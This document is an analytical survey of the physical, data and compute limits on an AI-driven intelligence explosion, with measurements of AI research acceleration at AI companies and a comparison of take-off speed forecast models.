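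Real training runs take months because they require so much arithmetic. A million H100s, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could do the arithmetic of GPT-4.5's training run in 4 to 17 days if they worked as efficiently as the chips OpenAI used.

### The largest possible run

Adding chips eventually stops helping because each chip gets a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time moving data. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it needs large blocks of work to stay busy.

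Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest training run that could finish in three months. With 2024 technology, chips start to lose efficiency above about 10^28 operations. The best existing connections between chips would raise this threshold to about 10^30. At about 10^31, delays alone take up the full three months, so adding chips doesn't help.

This "latency wall" exists because larger models need more training steps. Under the Chinchilla rule described earlier, a million times as much compute requires about a thousand times as much text. Batches can't grow as fast, because beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the direction of each adjustment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of compute. It would then grow only tenfold, and the run would need 100 times as many steps. Another study they cite found growth closer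 to the cube root, which would mean only 10 times as many steps, so training runs could grow larger before reaching the wall.

In 2024 they expected the first loss of efficiency in about three years and the wall in about seven, if the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Growth has since been less regular. They think better connections could raise the limits by at most another factor of 100. Going further would require larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and both may be difficult.

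Chip supply is a tighter limit than the wall. At a realistic speed, a run of 10^28 operations would need about 3 million H100s for three months, and one of 10^31 about 3 billion.

The wall matters more for shorter training runs. If the number of layers stays fixed, the shortest possible duration grows with the cube root of compute under the same assumptions. Cutting the time from three months to one week therefore shrinks the largest possible run by a factor of about 2,200, to around 5 × 10^27 operations. That is still at least eight times the size of GPT-4.5's run, so a company with enough chips could physically complete a run at recent scales in a week.

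### Run length and successive generations

On a fixed stock of chips, a company can shorten its training runs only by using less computation in each. Better algorithms make this possible, but the company must choose between shorter runs and more effective compute. Suppose training takes 100 days and researchers make it 64 times more efficient. The company could train an equally capable model in about a day and a half, spend another 100 days on a model with 64 times the effective compute, or compromise on a 12.5-day run with 8 times the effective compute.

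A company that always chose the largest model would produce fewer than four generations a year, however good its algorithms became. If it instead started with a 100-day run and made each run half as long as the last, any number of generations would fit into 200 days, until communication delays kept the runs from getting shorter. But each generation would improve on the last by less than it could have with a longer run.

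Davidson and Houlden model this trade-off in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. In a typical case, the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of efficiency if training took no time, and after every six with retraining. This difference barely changes their forecast.

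Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. They can fine-tune it, train it further with reinforcement learning or write better software around it. More efficient code for running the model can be useful the same day. These updates may give diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same, so they could shorten the wait for the next generation without removing the need for it.

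Reinforcement learning also has a sequential delay. If an AI system needs ten hours to attempt a task and training requires 1,000 rounds, each of which depends on the one before, training takes almost 14 months. More chips allow more attempts per round but don't shorten the rounds. As AI systems take on longer projects, this delay could become more important than the length of the initial training run.

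### The human brain as an existence proof

Human brains show that learning can be far more efficient than current AI training. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, or 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. GPT-4.5's training run used a few hundred times as many. By this estimate, a brain works about as fast as an H100 but runs on about 20 watts, one thirty-fifth of the power.

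They suppose that the first AI system able to take over all AI research will need a training run of 10^28 operations. Its training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. Nobody knows how many computer operations are equivalent to a brain's activity, or how large that training run will be, so they widen their estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

The comparison leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's learning method. The brain proves that an efficient method exists, but researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to find it. But the method has to fit in a genome of about a billion bits, so it can't be very long.

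### How much better than a brain?

Brains are probably not the best possible learners either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on them and guesses at the gain from each.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
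| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, partly because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. An earlier note by Davidson and colleagues had a range of 9 to 17.

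The largest item in the table comes from the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's synapses as parameters and its seconds of experience as tokens. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but experiences only about 10^9 seconds in 30 years, so by this rule it is far too large for the amount of data it learns from. A much smaller brain with far more experience could reach the same performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation.

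Tillman doubts this step. As he and Davidson discuss in their Forethought podcast, it implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which is a good reason for suspicion. Researchers derived the rule from language models that were far smaller than a brain and learned from text, and there is little reason to think it also holds for synapses and seconds of experience. Davidson and Houlden themselves note that the brain might follow a completely different rule.

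Without this item, the gains beyond the brain multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude. The other six items are also guesses. But even if no AI could ever learn more efficiently than a human, the gap of two to six orders of magnitude would still allow a 100-fold to million-fold improvement.

Progress could slow down long before software reaches its limits. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the return to research, r, falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it drops to 1 after one sixth of the distance, and from then on progress decelerates. This happens after a gain of about 70-fold if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, and after a gain of 10-fold if it is 6 orders away. Davidson and Houlden assume the steady decline in r and say this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction.

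### Can AI research run out of data?

AI systems learn from examples, and most of the good examples come from people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls a possible shortage of such examples a "data wall" and lists ways around it, including synthetic data, realistic simulations, self-play and methods that learn more from less data. It also raises the more basic concern that current systems may be poor at forming new concepts from raw observation, because they learn mostly from concepts that humans have already formed.

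The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, points out that AI research draws on many skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Even an AI that learned more efficiently couldn't get this knowledge from existing records.

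Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks that collecting enough recordings to begin training would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays would stretch an AI take-off by several years.

Companies that supply training data already face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI systems. To build environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and few good ones are available. He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

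Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. Once AI matches human researchers, however, he expects data to matter less, for three reasons:

- **Amount of data.** Software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and less data, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument, that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.
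- **Quality of data.** At present, companies improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. An AI better than any human would have to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. This is harder, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it.
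- **New techniques.** AI systems know current methods well because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough to teach it. AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples first, or become better at learning from a few.

Davidson expects the last two problems to slow an explosion, though he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. He also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make each generation harder to produce by about the same proportion. If three successive generations would otherwise take 6, 4 and 2.7 months, and data problems make each one take 50% longer, the generations take 9, 6 and 4 months, and progress still speeds up.

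The argument depends on the burden staying constant. If it grew by half with each generation, each of the three would take 9 months and the acceleration would disappear. This could happen if examples above human level became steadily harder to produce or check. Producing these examples also takes chips away from experiments. Transformer reports guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If that share doubled, the compute left for everything else would fall by a quarter.

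Past experience gives some support to both sides. Self-play let AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, master chess in four hours of training without human games. AI companies also generate mathematics problems and keep only those with answers they can verify. Chess and mathematics have clear right answers, but research ideas need experiments, so data on research judgement takes chips and time to produce. A shortage of data in AI research can therefore result from a shortage of compute for experiments.

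### Skills outside the data centre

People disagree more sharply about what happens after AI becomes very good at AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that in every field AI will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", meaning detailed records of experts at work.

Davidson thinks AI researchers would first invent a better learning method. AlphaZero's learning method works for both chess and Go, even though a system trained on chess plays Go badly. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. A better method developed on digital tasks could likewise learn other jobs from much less data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Davidson guesses that in competitive industries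 AI could learn most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

He has a strong argument that learning methods transfer between fields, and jobs that produce plenty of recordable experience may be quick to learn. Reed's objection is stronger where the necessary experience doesn't exist yet. No recording made in four months can show whether a decision will keep a company successful for 20 years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that advances in biology may also depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while still waiting for results in other fields.

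### Which limits cap speed and which cap the end point

Energy efficiency and software limits determine how far progress can go. Sequential work and missing data mainly determine how fast it gets there.

| Limit | What it caps | How far away |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | Speed | Already a delay of weeks or months per generation |
| Human and real-world data | Speed, and the range of skills | Already slows some training |
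| Communication delays | Size of a run in a given time | Efficiency falls above 10^28 operations in three months, and the wall is at about 10^31 |
| Software efficiency | End point on fixed chips | Perhaps 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated AI research |
| CMOS chips | End point for present chip technology | About 130-fold beyond the B200 in 16-bit operations |
| Landauer's bound | End point for all irreversible chips | About 6.5 orders of magnitude |

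Power also limits the number of chips. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could increase its share about 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy use by a further factor of 3,000, for a combined increase of about five orders of magnitude. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts, it already uses close to 1% of world electricity, and its share can grow perhaps 10- to 30-fold before it reaches the same 10–30% ceiling.

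## Observations inside AI companies: has research sped up, and why?

The physical limits allow much faster progress, but they don't show whether AI has started to speed up its own development. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much research their AI systems do. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, and why.

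### What AI agents finish without help

OpenAI groups the research tasks its staff give to AI agents by how long a person would need for each, and estimates how often the agents succeed unaided. According to company figures from September 2026, reported by Naam, the agents completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

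AI appears to work much more independently on benchmarks than in real research. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a four-hour horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the 15 minutes that OpenAI saw in its own research. He concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks imply.

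The gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks, but unaided success is a strict test. An agent that needs one correction during a three-hour task counts as a failure, though it may still save the researcher most of that time. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

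In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, so the exact shares are uncertain.

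Claude is strongest at tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models, including Mythos Preview, what to do next. Another Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session had ended and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

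In another test, Claude agents designed their own experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a problem that also limits small training experiments.

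### From lines of code to research output

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if every line were as valuable as before, research output would rise less than eightfold, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to one another.

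In a July 2026 note published by METR, Thomas Kwa estimates how much less. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI multiplies their code output by 8 but doesn't help with anything else. If coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, each researcher's total output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The exponent is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. The elasticity here concerns two kinds of work by the same person, not the substitution of researchers for compute. It turns out to make little difference:

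| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If coding and researchers' other work are complements, researchers who code faster will spend more of their time on the other work, so coding must have sped up by much more than eightfold to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. These effects almost cancel out when code output is eight times higher.

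Kwa gives several reasons why the true gain could be smaller:

- AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Using the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in total output falls to about 2.
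- Some of the extra code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have made tools such as a visualizer for the dependencies within a project, which nobody would have written by hand.
- Researchers may spend too much time coding with AI because they enjoy it.

But AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the gain from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

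Research also needs compute, so raising each researcher's output 2.83-fold speeds up research by less than that. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With compute held constant, the 2.83-fold gain makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher. If compute's weight were two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the 2.83-fold gain would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

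Code output has since grown so much that it may have stopped being a useful measure. Infobae, citing Anthropic's October securities filing, reports that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Under the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, that would mean 6.7 times the output per researcher and research almost 2.9 times as fast. This is well above METR's estimate that research is going twice as fast, so probably either the newest lines of code are worth much less than the old ones or other work has become more of a bottleneck.

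### What people report and what trials find

Employees' estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster than benchmark scores. According to Todd, the median Anthropic researcher reported a twofold gain in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. The median was fourfold a month later, with Mythos Preview. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls reported an average of about twelvefold with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

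Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even the March claim, taken literally, meant AI was as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6-fold, which would have made AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

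One reason for the exaggeration is that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes quick to do. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly people in its earlier trial had judged their own productivity.

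In that trial, open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In METR's (2026) follow-up with newer tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. These figures probably understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were more likely to drop out of the experiment. Trials are therefore becoming less reliable as the effect of AI grows.

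### Have capabilities accelerated?

Faster research should eventually make models improve faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for such an acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones.

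Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two separate straight lines fit the scores best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

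This acceleration is poor evidence that AI was improving itself. It began in 2024, before coding agents could do much research, and coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The three measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a later change, drawing on internal data and interviews with about 15 people at the company. METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and included models the company had never released. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

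That range is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of analysis, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

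The unreleased models help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time improvement when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer works when the internal models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data and finds that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The lasting acceleration could therefore be real but smaller than the headline figure.

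Most of METR's team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### Compute, hiring or AI?

Todd suspected in the spring that Mythos had done so well partly because Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger. METR later saw the company's training compute data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed a great deal to progress while growing no faster than before.

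This finding doesn't cover the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments and for running AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than on compute in all of 2025, so it probably had far more chips for both purposes. Critics who point to its growing compute spending may be right that hardware helped speed up research, even if training runs did not grow unusually fast.

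METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. It thinks other factors played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The interviews support both AI and hiring as explanations for faster research. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

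Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

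In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once the pace is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence.

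### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he thinks this feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. Smith's blog noahpinion summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, diminishing returns would make each improvement in AI less useful for finding the next, and faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

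Newer data have weakened two of these arguments since Naam wrote in September. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of their two- to four-hour tasks in October, and METR found an acceleration in models that the public had not seen. Diminishing returns remain a serious objection, because neither measurement shows how fast research is getting harder.

The growth models offer a rough way to test Naam's number. There, acceleration sustains itself once the product of the loop's elasticities exceeds 1. If a loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger has a product k of 0.1 to 0.2, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.1–0.2%, which leads to a smaller gain, and so on. When staff and chips grow steadily, the long-run growth rate of efficiency rises by a factor of

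1 ÷ (1 − k)

Naam's estimate would therefore make algorithms improve only 11–25% faster than they would without the loop.

METR's central figures imply a stronger loop. If training compute normally supplies half of all progress and its growth has not changed, algorithms must improve about 2.4 times as fast for AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This gives a k of about 0.6, so the loop would need to become about 1.7 times stronger, close to the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found. Even at METR's low end, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the loop would need to become only about 3 times stronger.

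This test assumes that the faster pace will last. If AI has automated most coding but little else, research may have had a one-time boost that fades as problems get harder. The same speedup would then come from a weaker loop, and Naam's estimate could still be right. Several more generations of models would help settle this, because only a strong loop should keep progress fast or speed it up further.

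### What a doubling shows about the limits

If the pace of research already depended almost entirely on the supply of chips, making researchers more productive would have little effect. A speedup caused mostly by AI therefore counts against hardware being such a tight limit at present, and against the extreme case in which more research work cannot make up for a lack of experimental compute at all. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments had grown no faster than before.

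A doubling is much weaker evidence of how fast research could eventually go, because today's data are consistent with a low ceiling on the speedup, a high one or none. If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive while compute stays fixed, the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights gives progress that is 1.7 times as fast at σ = 0.71, 1.8 times at σ = 0.83 and 1.9 times at σ = 1. METR's estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish these cases. With a thousand times as much labour, however, the speedups range from about 5 to 32, as calculated earlier.

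METR also looked directly for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, its view of them changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the result. Even if progress continues for the year, one of these limits could keep it from getting much faster.

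So far, AI has sped up research mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Full automation could remove the human bottlenecks and reveal a chip shortage that went unnoticed while research was slower.

The observations provide even less evidence about whether money is a constraint, since Anthropic sped up while its spending was rising steeply. They also do not rule out a shortage of data on research judgement as a constraint. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, so its scores could keep rising quickly while AI remained poor at choosing which experiments to run.

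## Forecasts: how each constraint changes predictions of take-off speed

The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show how fast AI would improve once it did all the research, so forecasters have to estimate that speed with a model or by judgement. They disagree partly because they model chips, money and technical limits differently.

### Davidson's 2023 model: chips and spending both grow

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run. Three quantities multiply to give that figure:

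effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's model, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the largest training run can use a growing share of the world's chips, up to a cap. At his best-guess settings, take-off lasts about 12 years with human researchers alone, and about 5 years when AI helps with software, chip design and the wider economy. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

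The model's most important input was the amount of compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Lowering the median requirement 100,000-fold shortened the median take-off from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls the test of individual inputs "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In Davidson's model, the median year for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

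### GATE: investment responds to what AI can earn

Davidson fixed the growth of spending in advance. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses how much of the world's output to invest in AI to maximise people's consumption over time. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Chips cost more each when the stock is expanded quickly. Hardware and software each have a maximum efficiency, which users can change.

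Epoch AI reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output. Economic growth would be 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while AI takes over most tasks.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested what happens when investment is weaker. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together these changes cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. They also assumed that workers who lose tasks to AI don't move to other tasks. With all three changes, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, whereas in the default version growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30%. Growth still passes 30% a year at around full automation, so the three changes slow the economic take-off without preventing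 it.

Even the weak version includes far more investment than the real world, which makes this result less reassuring than it looks. The default settings assume $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 60 times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on all their capital projects that year. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. Their test therefore doesn't show what would happen if spending stayed near 1% of world output.

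GATE also can't show whether scarce chips would stop a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000%. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), adds that the model omits data and can't represent training steps that must run in sequence. The model also only partly captures limits on electricity and chip factories.

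### Davidson and Houlden: no new chips at all

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI takes over all research at a company, and keep the company's compute fixed from then on. The starting point is the AI workforce imagined in the 2024 survey of AI company employees, with 900 times the labour of the human staff. The size of the explosion then depends mainly on three inputs:

- The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress jumps when AI takes over. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
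- The return to research, r, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software ranges from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute from chips and software combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone has to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of progress in one.

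| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They warn against trusting the exact numbers. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The 60% figure is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it seems. About 60% of the simulations start with a speed-up above 6, which is enough to produce more than three years of progress in one year without any further acceleration. The feedback loop matters more for the other results. At a constant pace, only about 21% of simulations would fit three years of progress into four months, and about 10% would fit ten years into one year.

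The published equations also show which inputs matter most. The table gives approximate first-year results when one input changes and the others stay at their medians. With every input at its median, the company makes a little over 4 years of progress.

| Input | Low value | Progress in first year | High value | Progress in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1 year | 32 | almost 7 years |
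| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1 year | 3.6 | almost 11 years |
| Distance to software limits | 6 years | just over 3 years | 16 years | 5 years |
| Gain from working in parallel | 0.15 | 4 years | 0.6 | 4 years |

The last input is how many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The return to research has the largest effect, followed by the initial speed-up. Both depend on how heavily research relies on chips.

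**Scarcer compute.** Davidson and Houlden already lower r twice to allow for fixed hardware. Their adjusted estimate falls from about 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, then to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to try new algorithms. A final correction, for software being closer to its limits by then, lowers it to 1.2. Without the two hardware corrections, r would be about 2.8, and the company would make about 10 years of progress in the first year.

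Their assumptions about compute may still be too generous. They weight research labour and compute equally, and under a simple formula 900 times the labour then gives a 15-fold speed-up. If compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the speed-up drops to about 6. Reducing the median speed-up and r in the same proportions leaves a little over one year of progress in the first year, which is hardly any acceleration.

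The model also sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which removes any ceiling on the pace of research. Epoch AI's manufacturing figure implies a sixfold ceiling, which would rule out more than three years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden give that outcome a 60% probability.

Moving the limits of software from 11 years of progress away to 6 reduces the company's progress by about a year in the median case. The effect on extreme outcomes is far larger, because in 40% of the simulations the limits are less than ten years of progress away, which makes ten years of progress impossible at any speed.

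**Slower investment.** A fall in investment after AI takes over can't affect this model's forecast, because the model already assumes the company buys no chips. In a variant, AI's help builds up gradually while compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Extra chips explain only part of that increase, because Davidson and Houlden also raised r and moved the limits further away for this variant.

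### The AI Futures Project: research taste and scarce experiments

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo and Lifland, divides the take-off into three stages. AI first automates coding, then becomes as good as the best human researcher, and then improves itself until it is far better than people at almost everything. The number of chips keeps growing throughout, though more slowly than in the past.

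The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste helps for longer, because the company learns more from each experiment. An explosion driven by taste alone is possible if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

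At Lifland's median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter.

The model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own figures are 30% and 60%. The three-year adjustment is much larger because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the economy. These effects are slow, but Lifland thinks they could matter within a year or more.

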